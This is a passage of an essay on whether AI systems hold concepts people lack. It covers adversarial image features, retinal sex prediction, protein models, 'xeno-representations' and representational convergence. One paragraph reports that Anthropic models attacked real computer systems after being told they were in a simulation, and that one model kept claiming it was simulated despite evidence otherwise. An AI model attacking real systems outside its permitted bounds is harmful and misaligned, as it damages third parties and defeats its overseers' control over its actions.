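4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

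In one version, the researchers chose the new class at random, so a picture's visible content was almost no help in predicting its label. In another, they followed a fixed scheme, for example assigning every dog to the class "cat" and every cat to the class "ship". Visible content was then misleading, because a network that relied on it would label real dogs as cats.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
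|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The networks did far better, so the faint patterns must occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict what they show. Under the fixed scheme, a photograph of a dog had visible features that the network had learned to connect with "cat" and a faint pattern that it had learned to connect with "dog". The network often classified the photograph as a dog.

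Ilyas and colleagues define these patterns precisely. Suppose there are two classes, with y = 1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats, and let f(x) be the strength of a pattern in image x. The pattern is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and it is robust if it remains useful after the most harmful small change, δ:

average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose ear shape averages 0.8 on this measure and a small change can reduce it by 0.1, to 0.7, where it is still useful. A faint texture might average only 0.2, and if a small change can reduce it by 0.5, to −0.3, it then points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use the texture as well as the ears.

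This would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools others, since they have learned the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images labelled by the fixed scheme. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that contain no useful pattern, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a pattern could also meet the definition by mixing something robust and useful with something fragile and useless. Ilyas and colleagues reply that networks trained on such mixtures would not have done well on ordinary photographs.

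### How much people respond to the patterns

People can sometimes tell how a network has misclassified an image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 abstract designs that a network had classified as objects, such as a round golden blob classified as a bagel. People had to choose between the network's label for the design and its label for another image. They picked the right label 74 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent.

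People might have chosen "bagel" over "pinwheel" by colour alone, so Zhou and Firestone asked another group to choose between the network's top two labels, which were "bagel" and "pretzel" for the blob. People still favoured the top label for 71 per cent of the images. But Dujmović and colleagues found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement depended heavily on which images and labels the researchers used, and fell to near chance when they controlled for such factors. People can also see the golden blob, unlike the pattern added to the panda, so these experiments tell us little about the panda.

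Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used changes that could pass for noise. In one experiment they altered two copies of a photograph, of an omelette for example, so that networks became more likely to classify one as a cat and the other as a truck. People had unlimited time to say which copy was more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Because both questions used the same two pictures, nobody could do well just by picking the more distorted one.

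The smallest alteration changed each colour of each pixel by at most two levels out of 255. People chose the copy that this alteration favoured on 52 per cent of trials, and a network not used to make the changes did so on 85.3 per cent. If viewers guess whenever the pattern has no effect, it affected people on about 4 per cent of trials (4 + 96/2 = 52) and the network on about 71 per cent. Inattention may account for a little of the difference. The effect on people is reliable but very small, and they made few errors when they only had to say what an altered picture showed.

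Some of these patterns may be faint versions of cues that people use all the time. Veerabadran and colleagues compared changes made to pictures with two types of network, and found that people were more influenced by changes from the type that tended to alter the edges of objects. People's choices correlated only weakly (0.16) with the strength of the altered edges, so most of what influenced them remains unexplained.

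### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner accepts that the patterns Ilyas and colleagues found are not noise, but he doubts we can conclude that they are properties of the objects in the pictures. They might be artefacts, by-products of the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph helps us work out where the sun was, but there was no flare in the scene, and its shape depends on the lens. Buckner also describes his visual migraines, in which a jagged blind spot spreads across the field of vision. When he lived in Germany, he had them only in one forest on his cycling route, where flickering sunlight set them off. The blind spot was therefore a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it was not part of the forest.

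We also can't call a pattern an artefact just because people do not see it. Many birds have a type of colour-detecting cell that people lack, so feathers that look dull to us may look vividly patterned to them.

A puzzle about prediction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman makes human perception look like an even less reliable guide. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so it is hard to say why we should expect later ones to be green rather than blue. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution had given us a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties such as green. Buckner points out that this gives us a reason to trust the properties we notice, but doesn't show that only those properties support good predictions.

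He suggests three ways to investigate a pattern:

- Trace its origin. Early networks for generating pictures often produced faint checkerboards. Researchers found the setting that caused them and developed a way to reduce them.
- Look for it with different methods. A pattern that appears however researchers build and train the network is less likely to be a by-product of one design.
- Intervene on it. Migraine medicine would have removed Buckner's blind spot without changing anything in the forest.

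The evidence from different methods is mixed. Networks of several designs learn the faint patterns, but all of them were trained to classify labelled photographs, so a quirk of the photographs or of this kind of training could affect them all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether patterns extracted from networks trained on labels are real, useful features.

Another proposal is that the patterns come from overlap between a network's features, which researchers call superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that adversarial examples exploit this overlap. In small artificial networks, they found that changing the overlap changed how easy the network was to fool, and that changing how easy it was to fool also changed the overlap. They could not control the overlap directly in realistic networks,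 so they do not know how much of those networks' vulnerability it causes.

Overlap alone would not explain why networks learn about real cats from altered dogs. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. It proposes that training a network to resist small changes makes it stop using fragile patterns, which leaves fewer features to represent and so less overlap. In artificial data where the researchers knew which patterns were fragile, the network dropped exactly those. On this view, the patterns can be real even if overlap makes them easier to exploit.

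### Telling men's eyes from women's

Nobody can describe the faint patterns in ordinary photographs well enough to look for them by eye. Researchers have made more progress with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. These photographs show the retina's blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Doctors use them to look for disease, but normally cannot tell from them whether the patient is a man or a woman.

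Neural networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on data from 284,335 patients and reported an area under the curve of 0.97. This means that if we picked one man and one woman at random, the network would rate the man's photograph as more likely to be male about 97 times in 100. It does not mean that the network classifies 97 per cent of single photographs correctly. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported only 0.80 with a more varied group of patients. It trained its own networks on far fewer images, so the lower score does not show that the 2017 networks relied on a quirk of their data.

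Maps of the regions that most influenced Poplin and colleagues' network highlighted the optic disc in 78 per cent of samples and the blood vessels in 71 per cent. The maps did not show which features of those regions the network used. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita and colleagues therefore measured properties that doctors already knew, such as the colour of the area near the disc, the disc's shape and the angle of an artery. A formula that combined several of these properties identified the sex correctly in 77.9 per cent of cases. But the team tested about 40 measures without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, about two would look significant by chance even if none differed between the sexes.

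In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues took their ideas from a network instead. They developed it with 4,746 images of healthy eyes, using about 70 per cent for training, then generated pictures showing what raised its confidence in "male" or "female". According to an earlier version of the work, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), the program made a retina more "male" by adding thick vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc. It added thick vessels even when it started from random noise.

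Pictures like these are easy to overinterpret, so Delavari and colleagues used them only to suggest hypotheses. They listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine were significant, and five of those appeared again in another 400 photographs. Men's retinal vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more nodes than women's. They also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker in men.

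Delavari and colleagues then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists in a brief training session. Before the training, the ophthalmologists performed at chance level, no better than 31 people without medical expertise. Afterward, they did significantly better (p < 0.001).

None of the five differences requires a new concept. Eye doctors already knew what vessels and branches were, but they didn't know that these differed between the sexes. Small differences in total length are also hard to judge by eye. This part of the network's success therefore seems to come from measuring familiar things more finely. As with AlphaZero's chess ideas, experts could learn some of what the network had found.

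Delavari and colleagues showed that the five differences exist in people's eyes, but not that the network depends on them. We do not know how much of the network's success the differences explain, because it may also use something else. Researchers could have a computer measure the five properties in each photograph and predict the person's sex from those numbers alone. If it did as well as the network on the same photographs, we would have no need to suppose that the network used an unknown property. Researchers could also edit only the vessels in a photograph and check whether the network's answer changed.

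Some patterns that networks use may not hold outside the data set. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a method for finding visible properties that affect a network's predictions. For smoking and high blood pressure, the method found wider veins and narrower small arteries, which doctors had already linked to those conditions. For sex, the network was more likely to predict "male" when the vessels of the choroid, a layer behind the retina, were easier to see, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. A panel of experts suspected that the men and women in this data set happened to differ in short-sightedness or eye pigment.

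Comparing men and women who are alike in those respects would test that suspicion. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks can also predict sex in people with diabetic eye disease. According to the Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*, the team matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of the disease. The network is therefore unlikely to have relied on those four factors, but short-sightedness was not among them.

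### Folded proteins

In biology, a network may have to predict things that people cannot see. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does in the body. A chain could take an enormous number of shapes (Buckner quotes an estimate of 10¹⁴³), but a real protein quickly settles into one of a few stable forms. Scientists used to predict these forms by modelling the energy of different shapes, and the models were understandable but had limited accuracy. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network system, then won the field's main prediction contest at its first attempt.

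Buckner suggests that such networks might succeed by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns across the whole chain that predict its shape but that people cannot follow. He supposes this for the sake of argument, and accuracy alone could not confirm it. A network might instead apply familiar chemistry more precisely than older models did, or recognise similarities to proteins in its training data. If it relied on similarities, it should do much worse on proteins unlike any it had trained on.

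Researchers can also look inside protein language models, which learn to predict amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as BERT learned to predict hidden words. Biologists have labelled many parts of known proteins, such as binding sites, where other molecules attach. A feature in the model that is active only at binding sites probably represents a concept that biologists already have. A feature that matches no label is harder to interpret. It might represent an unknown property, a mix of several known ones, or something that biologists understand well but have not yet labelled.

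Altering a binding site would test whether a structure predictor follows physics. Suppose a drug fits into a small pocket in a protein, and a researcher replaces the amino acids around the pocket with bulky ones that fill it, so the drug no longer fits. A network that had learned how atoms take up space should move the drug or report low confidence. If it left the drug in the blocked pocket, it would probably be relying on the protein's resemblance to proteins in its training data, even if it were accurate on unaltered proteins.

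If people could not follow a fingerprint, scientists would also need to test whether changing it in a laboratory has the predicted effect. Buckner thinks that if scientists could use a network's output to produce a particular fold by acting on the fingerprint, this would be strong evidence that the fingerprint was not an artefact. He adds that such control may be too much to require in some sciences, where it might be enough for a pattern to hold up in many situations. Even after a successful intervention, scientists might not understand why the fingerprint worked, but they could still use it to design drugs.

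## Concepts in a language model that people may lack

A protein fingerprint that scientists could use but not understand would be a strong case of alien understanding. People often call AI systems alien for weaker reasons, and it is easy to mistake evidence for a weak claim for evidence for a strong one.

### Three things "alien" can mean

The weakest claim is that AI systems have a different mix of abilities from people. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, writes that the intelligence of current systems is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". A system can become very useful or dangerous if it surpasses people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. The more things it surpasses them at, the harder it is to judge how capable it is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call such a system strange, but like a pocket calculator,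 it can have a very unusual mix of abilities without having any unfamiliar concepts.

An idea can also be alien because people were unlikely to think of it, even if they can understand it once they read it. The strongest claim is that a system uses distinctions that people cannot express. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) call these distinctions "xeno-representations" and ask whether language models contain any.

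People can express some distinctions that their language has no single word for. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. English uses "blue" for both, but English speakers can see the difference and describe it with two words. A xeno-representation would have no adequate counterpart in human thought, so we couldn't adequately express it with any number of words.

### Ideas that nobody was likely to have

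Researchers may miss a good idea because no group of them has the right mix of interests. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried to find such ideas automatically. They had a language model break 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, then grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". A typical paper combines three or four of these atoms.

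Two small networks then scored every possible combination of three atoms, about 3.35 million in all. One estimated coherence, or how plausibly the atoms would occur together in a paper. The other estimated availability, or how close the combination was to the past work of existing authors. The final score was

score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

where both quantities are on a scale with the average at zero, and β sets how much unavailability counts. Suppose that one combination has a coherence of 2 and an unavailability of −1, while another has 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 0.2 the first wins by 1.4 to 0.7. With β = 0.7 the second wins by 1.2 to −0.1.

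To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025 and checked its 10,000 highest-ranked combinations against the papers of 2025. Those papers contained 1,411 new combinations, of which a random list of 10,000 would have included about 12. The list ranked by coherence alone included 29, and the list with β = 0.4 included 40. With β = 0.6 the number fell to 16, little better than chance, yet the researchers used β = 0.7 to generate their ideas. Those ideas may still be good, since people are likely to be slow to publish ideas that are hard for them to reach, but one year of papers cannot confirm that they are.

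Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the resulting ideas an average of 4.03 for overall quality, the same as ideas from combinations that Claude had picked. Ideas from random combinations averaged 3.75. Claude wrote up all the ideas and may be able to make almost any combination sound reasonable. With ten ratings per method, the differences mean little. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their system can only recombine concepts already in the literature. Anyone who knows those concepts should be able to follow the result.

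Mathematics might offer a stronger case. Pierucci and colleagues recount that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About ten thousand AI agents had worked on it together, and OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute called the problem "apparently settled" while its formal evaluation continued. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether people will increasingly be able to verify machine discoveries before they understand them.

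A computer can check a proof written in Lean even if no mathematician has understood it. Such a proof might be too long or intricate for anyone to take in, but it would not contain a concept that people cannot express, because every term in it has a definition that leads back to terms mathematicians already use.

### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues argue from set theory that there are more possible distinctions inside a network than descriptions of them. A state, in their terms, is one layer's list of numbers at a given moment. A property divides the possible states into those that have it and those that do not. One property might be that the model is representing Paris. The reasoning, which goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor, can be set out like this:

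1. A description is a finite string of symbols, so we could in principle put all descriptions in a numbered list: d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on.
2. If the numbers in a state can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states. Choose an endless series of them: s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.
3. Let D be the property that sₙ has exactly when dₙ does not apply to it.
4. D disagrees with d₁ about s₁, with d₂ about s₂, and with every other description about at least one state. No description on the list picks out D.

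(Step 3 may look like a description of D, but it relies on a complete record of what every description applies to, and no description on the list can supply that.)

The mathematics is sound, but it applies equally to brains. If the activity of brain cells varies continuously, most properties of a person's brain states have no description either, and the same is true of the weather. So the argument gives us no reason to think that a language model is more alien to us than we are to one another.

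Real networks also have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and fall back on a weaker claim, that many properties have no short description. If there are N states, there are

2ᴺ

properties. Three on–off switches have eight states and therefore 256 properties. Three hundred switches have 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Since b binary digits can distinguish only 2ᵇ descriptions, a typical property of the 300 switches needs a description about 2 × 10⁹⁰ digits long. There are fewer atoms in the observable universe.

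But a network could not use such a property either. To treat two groups of states differently, it has to compute which group the current state belongs to, using only its weights. The weights are a finite description, so any distinction the network uses has a description not much longer than the network itself. A large model has billions of weights, far too many for a person to take in but very few compared with 10⁹⁰.

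Nearly all the properties in the argument are therefore irrelevant to what a model does. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most play no part in computation, and that only experiments can show whether a model uses distinctions that people lack. The length of a description is also a poor guide to what people can grasp. We recognise a friend's face at once, although a full description of how we do it would be very long.

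### Finding a representation before interpreting it

Researchers usually start with a human concept, such as refusal or truth, and look for something in the network that corresponds to it, for example with probes. A network could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why we have found no sign of extraterrestrials in such a vast universe. They argue that researchers keep finding familiar concepts because their methods are designed to find them.

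They propose working in the opposite order:

1. Look for a pattern of activity that recurs across many inputs, without deciding what it means.
2. Change the pattern and measure the effect on the output. Compare this with the effect of equally large changes in random directions.
3. Repeat the test on new data, with the procedure fixed in advance.
4. Map the pattern's relations to others, such as which ones are close to it and which changes leave it intact.
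5. Only then ask what it represents.

The second step tests whether

P(Y | do(z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(z))

Here z is the original activity, δ is the change and Y is something measurable in the output. The "do" means that researchers set the activity rather than only observing it. Y can be meaningless to people, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". A candidate xeno-representation is a stable pattern that affects the output, but attempts to interpret it fail or keep giving different results.

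Pierucci and colleagues give hypothetical examples of concepts that a language model might have and people may lack, but they report no real ones. In one example, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late step in a computer program that changes its result. A person might say that all three overturn an expectation, but the model could be grouping them by something more specific. In another, researchers gradually push a model's activity from "love" towards "Gödel's second incompleteness theorem". Any two points in a space have a halfway point, so this one matters only if the model behaves systematically there.

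Pierucci and colleagues also discuss an investigation that Anthropic published in 2026. Anthropic's models had attacked real computer systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it was not, and making it clearer that this was not a simulation did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues rightly say that this is not evidence of a xeno-representation, because "this is real" and "this is a simulation" are both ordinary ideas, even if we cannot tell which of them guided the model.

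Failing to interpret a pattern is weak evidence that nobody could. Researchers couldn't read Othello-GPT's record of the board with linear probes until they tried the labels "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". They could make little sense of the modular addition network's activity until someone recognised school trigonometry in it. If the researchers had given up sooner, they might have mistaken either pattern for a xeno-representation. A pattern can also be hard to label because it mixes several ordinary concepts, as many single neurons do.

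Researchers could get better evidence that people lack a concept by testing them. They could show volunteers thousands of passages, tell them how strongly a feature in the model responds to each, and then ask them to predict its response to new ones. If the volunteers never did better than chance, but the feature consistently affected the model's output, that would suggest they lacked the concept. Researchers would still have to rule out that the feature was a mixture of simpler ones, by checking whether several simpler features could replace it.

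### Could we recognise an untranslatable concept?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. Suppose explorers hear clicks from a cave and wonder whether they are speech. To find out, they have to connect the clicks with the speakers' beliefs, and to work out those beliefs, they have to assume that the speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as when it is raining. If every attempt at translation fails, the explorers have no reason to think the clicks are untranslatable speech rather than the sound of dripping water.

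Translation can fail in places, but we can recognise a failure only if we have translated most of the rest. Even then, Davidson thought, we need not conclude that the speakers have a different concept rather than different beliefs. This is a serious objection to the idea of a mind that shares nothing with ours. It is less of a problem for the claim that a language model has a few concepts we lack, because we can follow most of what the model writes.

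Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that an AI system could have concepts that people lack. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, then identifies a crucial factor. The system points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may not fit any of our categories, such as "disease" or "violence", or any combination of them.

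Their first reply to Davidson is that we might recognise that a system is classifying things even if none of our categories match its own. Their second is that his method of translation relies on beliefs and desires, so it may not work on AI systems at all. In their view, current systems have nothing like desires and only something analogous to beliefs.

The first reply is convincing for a single category. The second could backfire, since someone who accepts that a system has no beliefs or desires may conclude that it has no concepts either. To avoid this, Cappelen and Dever need another metasemantics, an account of what gives the system's internal states or outputs their meaning. If a bank's program prints "Lucie is high risk", the output might not mean that Lucie is high risk, because the words could have a different meaning there than when we use them. Cappelen and Dever argue that the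 states and outputs of AI systems may get their meaning in ways that have no counterpart in people. That is possible, but the argument is exploratory and does not show that this happens in any existing system.

Unlike Davidson's explorers, researchers who study networks can change an internal state and measure what happens. This gives them evidence about the state's role before they can translate it, but learning its role is not the same as discovering its meaning.

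Cappelen and Dever also consider how we could communicate with a system that had concepts we lacked. One way is to find a concept of ours that has a similar function. For instance, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so their meanings differ slightly, but a listener can often treat one as the other. Another way is to borrow the system's concept. They suggest we could use "gloobish" for whatever feature an AI system picks out when its red light flashes. As with Putnam's "elm", we could then talk about the feature without being able to recognise it.

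### Speaking a language without the right kind of mind

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that this kind of borrowing has no limits in principle. The essay is about languages in general and does not discuss AI. Its main example is a language spoken by angels, whose word "flurg" describes something no human word does. We can stipulate that a term F refers to whatever the angels mean by that word.

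The philosopher Matti Eklund objects that F would not represent the thing in the same way as the angels' word. "Socrates is wise", for example, shows that an object has a property, whereas a single letter with the same meaning does not. Richardson replies that we could stipulate a structure for the letter too. If the crossbar of an "A" stands for Socrates and the rest for wisdom, "A" shows the same structure as the sentence. He concludes that human languages can represent anything that any language can.

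People may lack a way of understanding the language. Richardson distinguishes understanding an utterance indirectly, which is knowing that it means such and such, from understanding it directly, which is hearing it and having the thought. He calls a language alien if understanding all of it directly requires mental resources that people do not use to understand human languages, or requires people to use familiar resources in a fundamentally different way. For example, if human languages do not require speakers to form mental pictures, a language that did would be alien even to people with vivid imaginations, though they might still learn it.

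Richardson's stipulations seem too easy, because people can't learn what structure F has just by declaring that it has the same structure as "flurg". He also admits that such stipulations might be impossible in practice. But this weakness supports his larger point that having a word for something is different from being able to think about it directly.

The distinction between indirect and direct understanding is useful for language models. Researchers who number a feature understand it indirectly, because they can say that "feature 4,812" stands for whatever the feature tracks. They would understand it directly if they could recognise what it tracks in a new passage. Whether they can depends on human minds as well as on the model. The account also separates an alien method from an alien concept. Claude adds 36 and 59 in an unusual way, but we have no trouble understanding the sum.

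### Do models converge on the same concepts?

Alien concepts might be temporary if all sufficiently capable systems came to represent the world in the same way. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar convergence in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, they move towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even when trained for different tasks and on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

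Researchers can compare two models by giving them the same inputs and checking which inputs each model represents as similar. The comparison can be local or global. For example, two hand-drawn maps of a country might match locally, because they show the same villages next to each other, but differ globally, because they place whole regions at different distances.

Fabian Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that the evidence for global agreement became much weaker once they corrected the similarity measures for model size. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore have been an artifact of size. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained after the correction. They call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

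Even perfect agreement among models would not show that people share their concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could independently arrive at a distinction for which people have no adequate description. Similarly, image classifiers of several designs have learned the same faint patterns, which people barely respond to. Language models also tend to train on similar text with similar methods, so they could agree for that reason and not because of what the world is like.

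Convergence among models is still some evidence that a pattern is real, since it is less likely to be an accident of one model. Some researchers think shared patterns are especially likely to match activity in human brains. Comparing models with people would test that directly. Disagreement among models is ambiguous too, because they could encode the same familiar concept in different ways.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that larger models will come to share all our concepts. They expect the gap to widen as machines become superhuman, because the machines will know how to do things we do not. But better performance need not depend on new concepts. A machine may calculate further ahead or measure familiar things more precisely. The network that told men's eyes from women's apparently relied in part on such measurement. Showing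 that the gap will widen therefore requires evidence about what the machines represent as well as how well they perform.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues take it as a premise that people and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing words for them. A new word can be useful without capturing every detail. "Doomscroll", for example, covers many different evenings and phones, but is still more specific than "do a thing". A new word can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

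A new word might also stop researchers from assuming that a model's concept is the same as the human one. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity matched the sentiment of reviews fairly well, which people called the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered. That is a sensible precaution, but neither name is evidence of how similar the two are.

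To demonstrate the idea, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a model's vocabulary and set their meanings using examples of preferred answers, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Two of the words taught the model human concepts, one for controlling the length of its answers and one for making them more varied. A third word stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, and they used it to study which kinds of answer the model rated highly.

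Hewitt and colleagues say that describing such concepts in ordinary words might always be possible but too cumbersome in practice, as if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one. They also accept that knowing the name of a concept is not enough to understand it, and that people can learn a new concept only if it is close enough to what they already understand.

The study in which four grandmasters were taught AlphaZero's chess ideas was too small and lacked the controls to show that machine concepts can be alien yet learnable, although some cite those ideas as proof. A stronger test would be to teach people a new word from examples and ask them to predict what a model will do in new cases. If they did better than people given the same examples without the word, the word would be helping them understand the model.

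### Different or less

Vallverdú (2026), in *Alien Epistemologies*, urges philosophers to treat unfamiliar forms of cognition as alternatives rather than failed copies of a standard human mind. He includes both AI systems and people with conditions such as autism. He offers an outlook, not new data, and gives no way to tell whether an unfamiliar system has a different concept or lacks one of ours.

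We can make that distinction by comparing how two parties sort the same things. Suppose a greengrocer sorts apples into eating apples and cooking apples. Her new assistant, who treats them all as apples, makes fewer distinctions, and a fruit grower who also divides the eating apples into sweet and sharp makes more. A machine sorts the same apples by whether they will rot before Christmas, and both of the greengrocer's groups contain some that will and some that won't. Neither the greengrocer nor the machine can produce the other's groups by merging their own, so the two ways of sorting differ in kind, and neither is a less complete version of the other.

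The machine has a concept that people lack only if it sorts successfully. If its groups were unrelated to how long apples last, or to anything else, it would just be bad at sorting apples. For the same reason, KataGo's failure to notice that a ring of stones is doomed doesn't count as a different concept of capture unless someone can show what that concept is and where it works.

One understanding can differ in kind from another and also be less complete in some respect. The machine knows more than the greengrocer about which apples will keep, but she knows more about which to bake. If she learned to recognise the ones that would rot, she could sort apples into four groups, by whether they will keep and whether to bake them, and would have an advantage over the machine. If she could never learn to do this, however many apples she studied, the machine's concept would remain alien to her, and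 she would still understand less than the machine about how apples keep.
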